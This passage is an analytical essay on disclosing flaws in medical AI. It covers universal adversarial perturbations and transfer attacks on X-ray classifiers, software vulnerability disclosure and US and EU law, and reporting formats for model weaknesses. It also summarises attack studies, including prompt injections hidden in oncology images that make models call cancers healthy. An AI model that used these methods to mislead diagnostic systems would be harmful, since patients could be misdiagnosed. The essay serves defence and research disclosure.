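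In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto (2021), two members of Hirano's team, built universal perturbations for skin, retinal and chest X-ray classifiers without using the models' weights. Their program starts with an empty pattern, repeatedly adds or subtracts a faint, smooth wave chosen at random, and keeps each change that lowers the model's total confidence in its original answers. Most of the resulting patterns succeeded between 40 and 90 percent of the time. Getting diseased X-rays classified as normal was less reliable. It worked about 95 percent of the time on one network, but on another the pattern did no better than random noise.

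A full run of the attack on the X-rays would take between one and two million queries, because the program tested each change on 200 images and ran for up to 5,000 steps, trying one or two changes per step. If a provider limited each user to 1,000 images a day, one account would need roughly three to five and a half years. The provider could also return only the diagnosis, without the confidence score that this method requires and that can reveal whether a patient's record was in the training data. Doctors would then lose a useful warning that the model is unsure. Neither measure helps against transfer attacks, because an attacker with a good stand-in model may need to send only the final altered image.

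Finally, a hospital can start from public weights, train the model further on its own patients and keep the result private. Bortsova and colleagues tested a similar setup. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on a small set of patients, then attacked them using attacks computed on stand-ins with the same architecture, trained on other patients. The AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.73 for lymph node tissue and from 0.69 to 0.58 for chest X-rays, but it fell from 0.88 to 0.13 in the eye task. A hospital can't know in advance which of these cases its own model resembles, but it has both sets of weights, so it can compute attacks on the public model and measure how many mislead the private one.

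## How a software flaw is reported, fixed and announced

A hospital that keeps its model's weights private can still run the model on software with a security flaw. Programmers can usually repair such a flaw, but somebody has to find it, tell the right people and get the new version onto the affected machines. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped finders and software makers do this since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which draws on that experience, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A large company has separate teams for most of these, but in an academic project one or two researchers may have to do everything between discovery and deployment alongside their research.

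### From private report to public advisory

The finder first looks for the project's security policy, usually a file named SECURITY.md that explains how to report a flaw privately. In its *Security Policy* for the MONAI toolkit, Project MONAI asks finders to open a draft security advisory on GitHub, a private page where they can discuss the flaw with the maintainers. The finder should describe the possible damage, list the steps to reproduce the flaw and, if possible, attach code that demonstrates it. MONAI's maintainers aim to reply within 72 hours. The team behind ca-biositing, a small academic project outside medicine, promises a reply within a week and an assessment within two, and warns that the time for a fix depends on its resources. Finders plan around these response times, so a longer deadline is more useful than a shorter one that the team misses.

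GitHub's private reporting works only if the maintainers have switched it on. If they have not, and the project has no security policy, GitHub advises the finder to ask publicly for a contact without revealing anything about the flaw.

Many reports to small projects probably go unanswered. A project may have no active maintainer once its grant ends or the student who wrote the code leaves. Even an active team can miss a report. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* says maintainers are notified of a private report immediately, but its *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* says they get no notification by default. Maintainers can check whether they are notified by sending a test report. A finder who gets no answer can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try to reach the project.

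After receiving a report, the maintainers try to reproduce the flaw. They can then accept the report, ask questions or reject it, according to GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities*. GitHub recommends that maintainers keep the finder involved, since the finder often knows of special cases in which an obvious repair would fail. A research group may need this help because it may understand its imaging method very well but know little about attacks on web servers.

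The maintainers also work out the severity score, ideally with the finder. They can request a CVE number from the draft advisory, and GitHub keeps the number private until they publish. Assignment takes one to three days, so GitHub suggests publishing an urgent advisory first and adding the number later. The MONAI Label advisory was published without a number, and on 21 November 2026 The Hacker News found that it still showed none, although the CVE record already existed. A hospital that searches for flaws by CVE number could easily have missed the maintainers' own advice.

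While the finder and the maintainers keep the flaw secret, someone writes and tests the fix. GitHub provides a private copy of the code for this work, so that maintainers can keep the fix hidden until the announcement. MONAI Label's maintainers revealed theirs too early. Volunteers can easily make this mistake, because an open project normally does all its work in public.

The maintainers should then publish the release and the advisory together. GitHub has often seen projects repair a known flaw without marking the change as a security fix, so downstream users had no reason to update quickly. A published advisory can also trigger Dependabot, a GitHub service that alerts developers whose projects use the affected package. A laboratory that installed the program by hand on a workstation gets no such alert, so someone there has to read the advisory and install the update.

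Some advisories are published before a fix is available. OSV (2025) lists a third flaw in the MONAI toolkit, CVE-2025-58756, which had no known fixed version when the entry appeared in September 2025. The toolkit loaded weights safely in one part of the code but unsafely elsewhere, so a malicious weights file could run an attacker's program on the computer that opened it. Researchers often download trained weights to save time, so this is a realistic way to attack a laboratory. Even without a fix, the notice gave researchers a reason to load files only from sources they trusted.

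### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

Many finders set a date on which they will publish a flaw whether or not a fix exists. GitHub gives 90 days as the usual target for dealing with a confirmed flaw, while CERT/CC's default is to publish 45 days after the first report. GitHub advises finders to tell the maintainers about any such date at the start. It considers publication without a fix acceptable if the maintainers ask for too much time or don't respond.

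The main argument for a fixed deadline is that secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 2 percent a month. The risk over three months of secrecy is then about 6 percent. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 15 percent, the three-month risk is about 39 percent, and users don't know to take precautions during that time. A deadline also helps when a company has the staff to fix a flaw but keeps giving them other work.

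However, publishing a flaw informs every attacker at once, including many who would never have found it. A small project may not have a fix ready by the publication date because its only programmer is ill or teaching, which leaves its users at risk. Medical products also take longer to fix because the manufacturer has to check that the new version still gives correct results. CERT/CC concludes from decades of cases that many disputes about disclosure have no single right answer.

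As a compromise, the finder can publish a short notice when the deadline arrives, naming the product and advising users to block outside access but leaving out how the attack works. This suits a labelling server, which can keep working behind a firewall. It is much less helpful if the only safe precaution is to switch off a device that patients need. A short notice also helps attackers more than it used to, because they can now set AI agents to search the named product for the flaw.

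### When attackers are already using the flaw

Once attackers are using a flaw, keeping it secret mostly leaves the software's users unaware of the danger. Google's security research team, Project Zero, therefore gives developers seven days instead of its usual 90 before publishing details of such a flaw. A small project can rarely prepare a good release in a week, but it can warn people and suggest a temporary protection.

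The response to the MONAI Label flaw met the ordinary 90-day standard, since the repaired release came out 73 days after Amazon found the attacker's server. But this flaw had been exploited, and users waited 69 days after that discovery for an advisory. According to Greig, Amazon warned the targeted universities with help from a government partner. Other laboratories using the software had no public warning during those weeks, although outsiders could have written files to any server they could reach that still had its login turned off.

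Defenders often learn of such flaws by watching attackers, as Amazon did. The Hacker News describes a similar case in which Google found a script that attackers could use to bypass the second login step of a popular open-source administration tool. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and worked with it on a fix. In these cases, the finder knows about the exploitation before the maintainers do and needs to state it clearly in the report, or the maintainers may treat the flaw as routine.

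### United States law

US medical device law places the duties on manufacturers and leaves the maintainers of open-source components alone. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, a company applying to the FDA to sell such a device has had to do the following:

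- submit a plan for finding and dealing with flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure;
- maintain the device's security and provide patches, on a regular schedule for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device.

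The list of components matters because a manufacturer that has forgotten a component is in its product can't act on an advisory about that component. However, section 524B does not apply to a device that the manufacturer submitted before that date, unless a later change requires a new application.

The FDA explains in its premarket cybersecurity guidance what it expects an application to contain. The agency added a part on section 524B in June 2025 and updated the document in February 2026 to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it will probably find it harder to get its device authorised.

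Separate FDA guidance from 2016 covers devices already on sale. A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health normally has to report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting the correction. For a security flaw, the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the manufacturer knows of no death or serious harm from the flaw, tells customers about the flaw and any interim protection within 30 days of learning of it, distributes a fix within 60 days, and belongs to an organisation that shares information about such flaws. This gives manufacturers a good reason to warn customers early.

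A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It has five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

### European Union law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines but excludes medical devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of other products with digital elements have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) mentions baby monitors, smartwatches and apps among the products covered.

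*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the reporting timetable. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. All three go through one online platform to a national security response team, which normally passes the information on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, the team can delay passing it on, which is a sensible precaution because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for attackers.

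The reports go to authorities, but the Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. A rule like this would have closed the gap before the MONAI Label advisory if it had applied to the maintainers. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

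A university group that gives its code away and earns no money from it is generally outside the Act. Donations or contributions from a company do not by themselves make a project commercial. But a company that sells a version of the same code is the manufacturer of that version and has all of a manufacturer's duties.

The Act's middle category, the open-source steward, is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. Stewards must have a security policy and, as ENISA notes, report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. The categories can be hard to apply to projects such as MONAI. NVIDIA and King's College London started it, companies and hospitals build on it, and anyone can use it for free. Its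 legal position depends on which organisation supports or supplies a particular version, and on what terms.

Medical devices and laboratory diagnostic products have their own EU regulations, (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746, which require manufacturers to build in information security and report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if it led, or might lead, to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. If a manufacturer plans to prevent such an incident by changing devices already in use, it must normally inform the authority first. It must also send users a safety notice.

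If attackers use a flaw in a diagnostic program to copy files without endangering any patient's health, the device regulations may set no fixed deadline for reporting it, while the maker of a baby monitor has 24 hours to report an exploited flaw. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the device regulations so that manufacturers would also have to report exploited flaws. The same proposal would extend the general deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 to 30 days.

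### The same flaw in a research server and a medical device

Suppose a doctoral student finds that an open-source upload component can write files outside its folder. A university uses the component on a server for labelling scans, and a manufacturer has built it into an authorised program that marks possible tumours for radiologists. The table lists the main legal duties and the FDA's 30- and 60-day conditions.

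| Who, and what has happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial maintainers, flaw exploited | No duty under device law | No duty under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| University, patient data exposed | Tell patients within 60 days if the health privacy law HIPAA covers the data | Tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Manufacturer, serious risk but no known harm | Tell customers within 30 days and fix within 60, or report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it | Report within 15 days if the flaw counts as a serious incident, and normally notify the authority before a safety correction |
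| Manufacturer, device may have contributed to a death | Tell the FDA within 30 days, or five working days in urgent cases | Tell the authority within 10 days |
| Hospital, device may have contributed to a death | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | National rules apply |

The student has no duty under any of these laws, and CERT/CC recognises doing nothing as a reasonable choice in many situations. If the student does report the flaw, the maintainers can warn the university through an advisory, but they probably don't know that the manufacturer uses their code. The manufacturer has to notice the advisory and check its own list of components. The time limits in the FDA guidance start when the manufacturer learns of the flaw, so a company that rarely reads advisories gets more time than a careful one. The required plan for monitoring flaws is meant to prevent this.

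The manufacturer may also be poorly prepared for a security report. CERT/CC has met many vendors that are skilled in safety engineering and regulatory compliance but have little ability to handle reports about internet security. A student who writes to such a company might reach customer service staff who don't know what to do with the message.

Different rules apply if another company sells the component in a labelling tool for research only. The tool has no medical purpose, so it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act instead of the device regulations. If attackers exploit the flaw, this company must warn the authorities within 24 hours. The maker of the tumour program may have 15 days or no fixed deadline, even though the program's mistakes could affect a diagnosis.

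### Flaws found by AI

AI tools have made it much easier to search for flaws, but someone still has to check each report. *Add SECURITY.md to project root*, a proposal for the AI module of the web publishing system Drupal, describes more people running AI-assisted scanners on the module, which had no security policy, and some posting unverified flaws in public. Maintainers waste time on the false reports, and attackers learn about any real flaws.

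Checking reports can quickly overwhelm a small team. If a researcher can spare four hours a week for security and each report takes three hours to check, five reports a month would nearly fill that time, and twenty would need 60 hours. A real and urgent flaw could wait for weeks behind false ones. A policy like MONAI's, which asks for steps to reproduce the flaw, helps by moving some of the checking to the finder, whose AI tools can often do that work too.

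AI can also help with repairs. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's new model can find a flaw, confirm it and write a patch without human help. The model scored 68 percent on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, which tied for the best result. At that level it can save a maintainer a lot of work, but the maintainer still has to test the patches before merging them. GitHub recommends that maintainers who find a flaw search the rest of the project for the same mistake, and AI agents are well suited to this repetitive work.

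Large companies can respond quickly to flaws found by AI. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that an AI model uncovered flaws in Java in November 2026 and that Oracle released a critical update the same day. A university project rarely has anyone on call to prepare a release, so it may need outside help. In July 2026 CPO Magazine described government guidance that suggests supplementing a supplier's own disclosure programme with government teams or independent intermediaries. An intermediary could remove duplicates and false reports before they reach the maintainers, which would probably help a small project more than another automatic scanner.

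Closed products face the same growth in discoveries. Riley (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, that Google made its new model available first to selected defenders. In tests by the security company Wiz, the model probed live web systems without their source code and was better at finding flaws than an earlier Google model. Wiz also uses the model in a free programme that scans critical public infrastructure.

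When Google launched a new Gemini model, it announced that the model had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Bruce (2026) notes in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* that Google did not name the vendor. According to Zorz, Google also did not reveal whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

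Withholding the name is normal if the vendor is still working on a fix. But hospitals couldn't tell from the announcement whether they used the software, while attackers learned that a serious flaw existed. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, and gives the date its deadline expires, but no technical details. If Google had done the same here, hospitals could have asked the vendor for advice and watched for the update. Instead, they could only ask each of their software suppliers whether Google or Wiz had contacted them.

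## How to report a model weakness that has no patch

The procedure for reporting software flaws is meant to get a repaired version to users before attackers learn of the problem. A researcher who finds that a diagnostic model misreads altered X-rays can follow it too, but there is usually no repaired version to release.

### Why the software procedure fits poorly

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the faulty code or retires the whole system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the weakness in place. Hirano and colleagues tried retraining COVID-Net, but newly computed patterns still misled the retrained model. By that definition, the retraining was a mitigation, and the only fix was to stop using the model.

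When a weakness has no patch, there is no obvious point at which to stop keeping it secret. Repairing a path traversal flaw is a definite task, but a developer who asks for three months to make a neural network robust will probably need more time at the end of them, and users will have been unaware of the problem throughout.

The weakness also rarely affects only one product. Hirano and colleagues expected it in every neural network that detects COVID-19 from X-rays, because researchers had already found it in many other network designs. By the time they wrote their paper, three other teams had proposed systems inspired by COVID-Net, and a private report to COVID-Net's developers would not have reached those teams. Loughzali and colleagues describe a similar problem with the image tokenizer MedITok. They point out that a weakness in a shared public component can spread to the models built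 on it, as it did to LLaVA-Med, and that nobody has yet tested which other systems inherit it.

Even a well-hardened new version helps only the people who hear of it, validate it and switch to it, and the old weights keep working as before.

### Whether a model weakness can have a CVE number

CVE numbers matter because much of the security industry relies on them. Spring and colleagues explain that the US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have one. When government rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanners similarly identify the software on a machine and look up its version. If a weakness appears only in an academic paper, a hospital's security staff will probably never hear of it. Spring and colleagues found no clear line of communication between the researchers who study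 attacks on models and the people who run the systems.

Ordinary programming mistakes in machine-learning software easily get CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if weaknesses in learning algorithms and in specific trained models also got CVE numbers.

The CVE rules in 2020 had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to the roughly 120 organisations that could assign CVE numbers. If a product's owner considered a problem a vulnerability, the assigning organisation had to accept that. If the problem broke the product's security policy, the organisation was supposed to count it as a vulnerability. If somebody merely reported a new problem with a negative impact, the organisation could decide either way. COVID-Net's developers could therefore have made the weakness eligible by calling it a vulnerability. If Hirano's team had applied without them,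 the outcome would have depended on the judgement of whoever handled the request. Anyone applying today should check the current rules.

There were few precedents to guide that judgement. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions only two machine-learning entries that MITRE, which leads the CVE programme, recognised. The first, CVE-2019-20634, describes a weakness in the model behind Proofpoint's email filter. Outsiders could collect the scores that the filter gave to messages, train a copy of the model, and use the copy to write emails that the filter would let through. This method is close to the stand-in attacks on medical classifiers. The second, CVE-2023-29374, concerns LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models. LangChain ran code that a model had written, so a malicious prompt could take over the computer, but programmers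 could prevent this by changing ordinary code.

How much a number covers also matters. Under the 2020 rules, one number could cover a communication standard and every program that used it, but only if there was no secure way to use the standard. Spring and colleagues also cite a precedent for algorithms, an entry for the old checksum algorithm MD5. A similar entry for neural image classifiers would apply to almost every imaging AI in a hospital. A vulnerability scanner would flag all of them permanently, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alert because they would have nothing to install.

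An entry for one set of weights would be more useful because it could name the affected file, state that no complete repair exists and list precautions. The catalogue already contains software flaws that had no fix when they were published, such as the unsafe loading of weights in the MONAI toolkit. The general problem has an entry in a separate catalogue of types of mistake, the Common Weakness Enumeration. That entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition software that mishandles deliberately altered inputs.

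### What a report should contain and who should receive it

Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate reporting system for models instead of extending the one used for software. In coordinated flaw disclosure, the finder first tells the developer and allows time for a response, as with software. A new catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, would then list flaws in machine-learning models, as CVE does for programs. "Flaw" here covers model weaknesses as well as mistakes in code.

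In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present the most developed proposal, a working reporting tool. They built it after surveying 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI and consulting 49 experts. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that can violate a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition doesn't require an attack, so a retinal model that misses a membrane because someone saved the scan in a different file format would qualify. Patients are more likely to encounter that problem than a pattern computed to fool the model.

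The survey helps explain why so few finders report anything. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know the reporting channels existed. Four of the 12 forms accept reports only about the products of one company, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so they cannot be used to report a flaw in an academic X-ray model. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let the finder stay anonymous. Organisations that receive a report do not normally pass it on, so someone whose attack works on six models has to find and complete several different forms.

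FLARE-AI has six required fields, followed by further questions that depend on the first answers. The finder can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and public registries at once, or download it and send it privately. The FLARE-AI team worked with CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face, among others. Hugging Face is a particularly useful partner for medicine because it hosts many of the open medical models.

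*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a system that could help warn users whom a model's developers don't know about. A coordination centre would label each report with the models and types of harm involved, and anyone could subscribe to a label. Meta, for example, might subscribe to the name of one of its own models. A hospital could subscribe to the names of the diagnostic models it runs and receive a warning even if their developers had never heard of the hospital. LLaVA-Med's developers could subscribe to "MedITok".

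These tools were designed mainly for general-purpose AI, and the organisations that Longpre and colleagues consulted include no hospital or health regulator. A general form may omit details that a medical report needs. Developers told Longpre's team that they need the exact model version and how the finder accessed it, but most forms collect only the model's name. For an open model, the report should identify the weights file, ideally by its checksum, because two hospitals that both say they run COVID-Net may have different weights.

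A useful report to COVID-Net's developers in May 2020 could have fitted on one page:

- **Model:** COVIDNet-CXR Small and Large, downloaded from the public repository on 1 May 2020.
- **Problem:** One faint pattern, added to any X-ray, makes the models report COVID-19 in almost everyone. Other patterns make them call most diseased lungs normal.
- **What an attacker needs:** The public weights to compute the pattern, and a way to change images before the model reads them.
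- **Evidence:** Results for 231 test images, with random noise of the same strength for comparison, and a warning that only 31 of the images show COVID-19.
- **Steps to reproduce:** The attack settings and the code, sent privately.
- **Others affected:** Three systems inspired by COVID-Net, and probably most networks for the same task.
- **What helps:** Retraining reduces the effect but does not remove it. A doctor should read every image, whatever the model reports.

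The last two items matter most when a weakness has no patch, because the recipient learns from them whom else to warn and what users can do in the meantime.

### What the authors of attack studies did

Among six studies of attacks on medical or general AI models, only one describes telling developers before publication. In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) attacked five models that researchers use to analyse DNA sequences, for example to predict whether a gene variant causes disease. One of the attacks cut the accuracy of DNABERT-2, a widely used model, by more than 90 percent on nearly all of 26 tasks.

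Luo and colleagues wrote to the developers of DNABERT-2, Nucleotide Transformer, HyenaDNA and GenomeOcean. Their paper reprints a sample letter, which outlines the findings, offers early access to the altered sequences and test scripts, and asks for comments on risks and possible defences. The letter is a good template for other researchers, but it gives no publication date, so the recipients could not tell how long they had before publication. The team later released everything publicly, including a large set of ready-made altered sequences.

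In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) hid written instructions in medical images, telling the model to describe the organ as healthy. GPT-4o missed 22 percent of cancers in the original images and 89 percent with the instructions added. The team published the prompts, images and answers. In their ethics statement, they argue that disclosure will encourage better defences and warn readers not to use the method on real systems without permission. The statement does not mention contacting the companies whose models they tested.

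Ghosh and colleagues, who altered the background of medical images, acknowledge that someone could use their method to produce dangerous misdiagnoses. They released the code anyway, arguing that exposing the weakness before criminals exploit it will lead to more secure models. Loughzali and colleagues justify their release by noting that they attacked only public tokenizers and tested defences alongside every attack. Their argument is weaker because none of the defences worked for every use of the tokenizers.

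Liu and Lao (2026) explain their choice in the most detail in *VisInject*. They altered pictures to try to make four small, general-purpose open models repeat an attacker's chosen phrase. The alterations disturbed 66.4 percent of the answers, but the exact phrase appeared in only 2 of 6,615. Liu and Lao released the images and code so that others could check this largely negative result. They did not contact the companies behind the leading closed models because the attack failed on GPT-4o, though they had tried it there only once, by hand, and kept no transcript. The attack disturbed three of the open models almost every time, but the paper does not say whether Liu and Lao told the open models' developers.

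| Study | Target | Contact before publication | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano and colleagues | Open X-ray models | None mentioned | Code |
| Luo and colleagues | Open DNA models | Wrote to four teams | Code and altered sequences |
| Clusmann and colleagues | Closed general models | None mentioned | Prompts and altered images |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Open and closed models | None mentioned | Code |
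| Loughzali and colleagues | Open image tokenizers | None mentioned | Code |
| Liu and Lao | Open general models | None with closed-model companies | Code, altered images and a demo |

Some of these teams may have emailed the models' developers without mentioning it in their papers. They have little reason to mention it, because journals don't seem to ask. *Nature Communications* published the reviews of *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, a study from Zhiyong Lu's team. Over several rounds, the reviewers asked for newer models, better statistics and more work on defences, but none asked whether the team had told the models' developers. A question on the submission form would show which teams notify developers and would probably lead more teams to do so.

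None of the six papers reports a reply from a developer, so they provide no evidence on whether advance notice makes medical models safer, which is the main benefit its supporters expect.

### Publishing at once or notifying first

The case for publishing at once is strongest for open models, because a public notice may be the only warning that reaches their users. Users can respond without a patch, for instance by having a doctor check every image or by no longer letting the software decide alone. Delaying publication also hides little from a capable attacker, since researchers described the basic attack method in 2014 and universal patterns in 2017.

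Notifying the company first makes more sense for a closed service, because the company can change the model for every customer at once. Clusmann and colleagues found that adding a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent. The company could have tested and added it within days. The sentence did not protect the other three models, so their makers would have needed longer. Clusmann and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily remove the weakness altogether.

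Advance notice is somewhat useful even for an open model, because the developers can check the result, point out a newer version and prepare a warning for users. This delays publication only slightly if the notice period is short and the finder sets the publication date at the start. A paper often spends months in review, and the finder can notify the developers during that time if no preprint is online yet.

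Treating the finding, the attack code and the finished attack material separately reduces the disagreement. Users need the finding to protect themselves, and researchers need enough detail to judge whether it is true. There seems to be no good reason to keep the finding private for more than a few weeks when no patch is coming.

Attack code lets other researchers repeat the test and try it on their own models. It also saves attackers some work, though often not much. Hirano and colleagues used a public toolbox that already contained the untargeted attack, and had published the targeted version earlier. Withholding their code would have delayed a competent attacker by days at most. AI agents can now write working code from a description of a method, so withholding code achieves even less than it did in 2020. Doing so may still be worthwhile for a new and complicated attack like the one by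 Ghosh and colleagues, which also works to some extent on closed models.

Finished material, such as a pattern file that works on a particular model, is different because an intruder who knows nothing about neural networks can use it. Liu and Lao went further by publishing a web page where anyone can upload a photo and download an altered copy. They consider the potential for misuse low because the attacker's phrase rarely appears in the answer. That reasoning would not hold in medicine, where an attacker can cause harm without a particular phrase, for example if the answer goes off topic and fails to mention a tumour.

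Withholding finished material also hinders defenders. Developers can train on the altered DNA sequences that Luo and colleagues released, and a hospital without machine-learning staff could use a ready-made pattern to test a product it has bought. The finder can meet most of this need by sending the material to developers and hospitals that ask for it. Withholding instructions like those of Clusmann and colleagues is pointless, because anyone can write "say it looks healthy" on an image.

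For a medical model, the most sensible default is therefore to notify the developers, publish the finding a few weeks later whether or not they have replied, and share finished attack patterns only on request. Researchers can usually release their code with the finding.

### COVID-Net in 2020

Hirano's team could have first contacted COVID-Net's developers, who already invited researchers to write to them. It should then have contacted the three teams whose systems COVID-Net had inspired, since those systems were likely to have the same weakness and the teams could test for it. CERT/CC could have helped reach others. There was no authorised medical device to report to a regulator, and no list of hospitals using the model.

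Two weeks' notice would have been enough. It would have moved the preprint to late May or early June and given COVID-Net's developers roughly a month to test their three new models against the attack, and perhaps harden them, before releasing them on 26 June. Five rounds of the retraining that Hirano and colleagues describe take 25 passes through the data, compared with 22 for the original training, and also require computing dozens of patterns. A team that had trained the original model could plausibly have done this in a month, though it might reasonably have decided that additional COVID-19 images would help patients more.

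A longer delay would have gained little, because no delay would have brought a complete repair. The 90 days usual for software would have kept the finding private until August, while other groups kept building similar systems without knowing about the weakness.

The preprint could have included the results, the retraining method and the code but left out the finished patterns. Withholding them would have protected patients only slightly, because the weights, images and attack toolbox were all public. There is also no sign that any hospital relied on the model.

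The most lasting benefit of writing to the developers might have been a short warning in the README that small, deliberate changes to an X-ray can reverse the model's answer and that retraining only partly helps. The developers could have added it in less than an hour, and people who downloaded the model years later would still have seen it.

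## How attack studies portray the model's developers

COVID-Net's README doesn't warn about the attack, so people who heard about it probably did so from the paper by Hirano and colleagues, which contains opinions as well as measurements. They chose COVID-Net's models as "representative" of networks that detect COVID-19, and they praise the project's openness. But they also suggest that COVID-Net's "tailored" design made it unusually vulnerable, complain that many teams had built COVID-19 detection networks "while ignoring the vulnerability", and warn against "facile applications". Their experiments support some of these claims much better than others.

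### What two models from one project can show

The basic finding is secure, since both versions of COVID-Net misread most X-rays once the researchers had added the pattern. But the same developers built both versions from the same dataset, so together they support wider conclusions little better than a single example would.

COVID-Net was representative in that it was an early open model and other teams had already built on its ideas. Its structure was less typical. Wang and colleagues used a computer search to design much of the network, and they believed that one of its recurring building blocks was new. Hirano and colleagues also call VGG and ResNet "representative", though they contrast these two standard network designs with COVID-Net. They rely on COVID-Net being typical when they generalise from it, but on its being unusual when they criticise its design.

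The criticism of the design has the weakest support. It relies on a comparison with earlier attacks, which needed stronger patterns to fool networks that classify everyday photographs. But those studies used different images and classes, and one also computed its patterns with a different method. Hirano and colleagues themselves suggest two explanations unrelated to a tailored design: X-rays resemble one another, and networks tend to be easier to fool when their input has more pixels. If either is right, an ordinary ResNet trained on the same X-rays would be about as easy to fool.

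Hirano and colleagues could have tested whether COVID-Net's design made it vulnerable. Wang and colleagues trained VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on COVID-Net's public dataset for their own paper, and the two networks classified 83.0 and 90.6 percent of the test images correctly, against 93.3 percent for COVID-Net. Hirano's team could have trained the same two designs and attacked all three networks in the same way. If ResNet-50 had resisted the 2 percent pattern, COVID-Net's design would have been a plausible cause of its vulnerability. Without that test, the remark is a guess about a named project, although Hirano and colleagues hedge it with "seem".

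The claim that all COVID-19 networks probably share the weakness is more reasonable, but its support comes from earlier studies of other designs, and the attack on COVID-Net adds little. The 2 percent figure doesn't carry over to other networks, which might fail at a much lower or higher limit.

It is hard to tell whom the warning about "facile applications" is meant for. Hirano and colleagues don't name any hospital or company that had used such a network carelessly. COVID-Net is the only system they tested, so many readers will assume the warning is meant for its developers.

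### What COVID-Net's developers had said

Wang and colleagues wrote in the abstract and conclusion of their paper that COVID-Net was "by no means a production-ready solution". In the README, they say the models are at a research stage and not meant for direct clinical diagnosis, and they ask people not to use them to diagnose themselves.

The developers had given these warnings before Hirano's team copied the repository on 1 May 2020. VentureBeat's *DarwinAI wants to help identify coronavirus using X-rays* (2020) quoted the first warning on 25 March, and Datanami's *DarwinAI Unleashes COVID-Net* (2020) reported the warning about clinical diagnosis on 30 March.

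Hirano and colleagues mention that the developers intended COVID-Net as a reference model, but they leave out both warnings. In Wang and colleagues' abstract, the phrase about production opens a sentence expressing the hope that researchers and "citizen data scientists" will build on the network. Hirano and colleagues closely paraphrase the rest of that sentence but drop its opening and turn the hope into a prediction. The omission may well be innocent, since they were explaining why the project mattered. But a reader who knows only their paper could think they were correcting the developers, who had urged caution first.

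The developers were more modest in some places than in others. According to VentureBeat, DarwinAI wanted to give doctors a quick way to triage patients, though the dataset then contained 68 X-rays from only 19 people with COVID-19. Ella Kazerooni, who chaired the American College of Radiology's thoracic imaging panel, questioned the need for such a tool because patients would need a laboratory test anyway. The University of Waterloo's *Tackling the coronavirus pandemic* presented AI-assisted X-ray screening as a way to supplement scarce swab tests. The developers were mostly stating what they hoped to achieve, and VentureBeat also reported that the early version could raise many false alarms.

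One claim in the scientific paper does go too far. Wang and colleagues used a tool to mark the regions behind the model's predictions for several X-rays, and concluded that they had validated that COVID-Net did not rely on improper information. A few examples can't establish that. The paper also doesn't discuss deliberately altered images, although *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had already examined ten attacks on two standard networks. The developers could reasonably have added a sentence about this.

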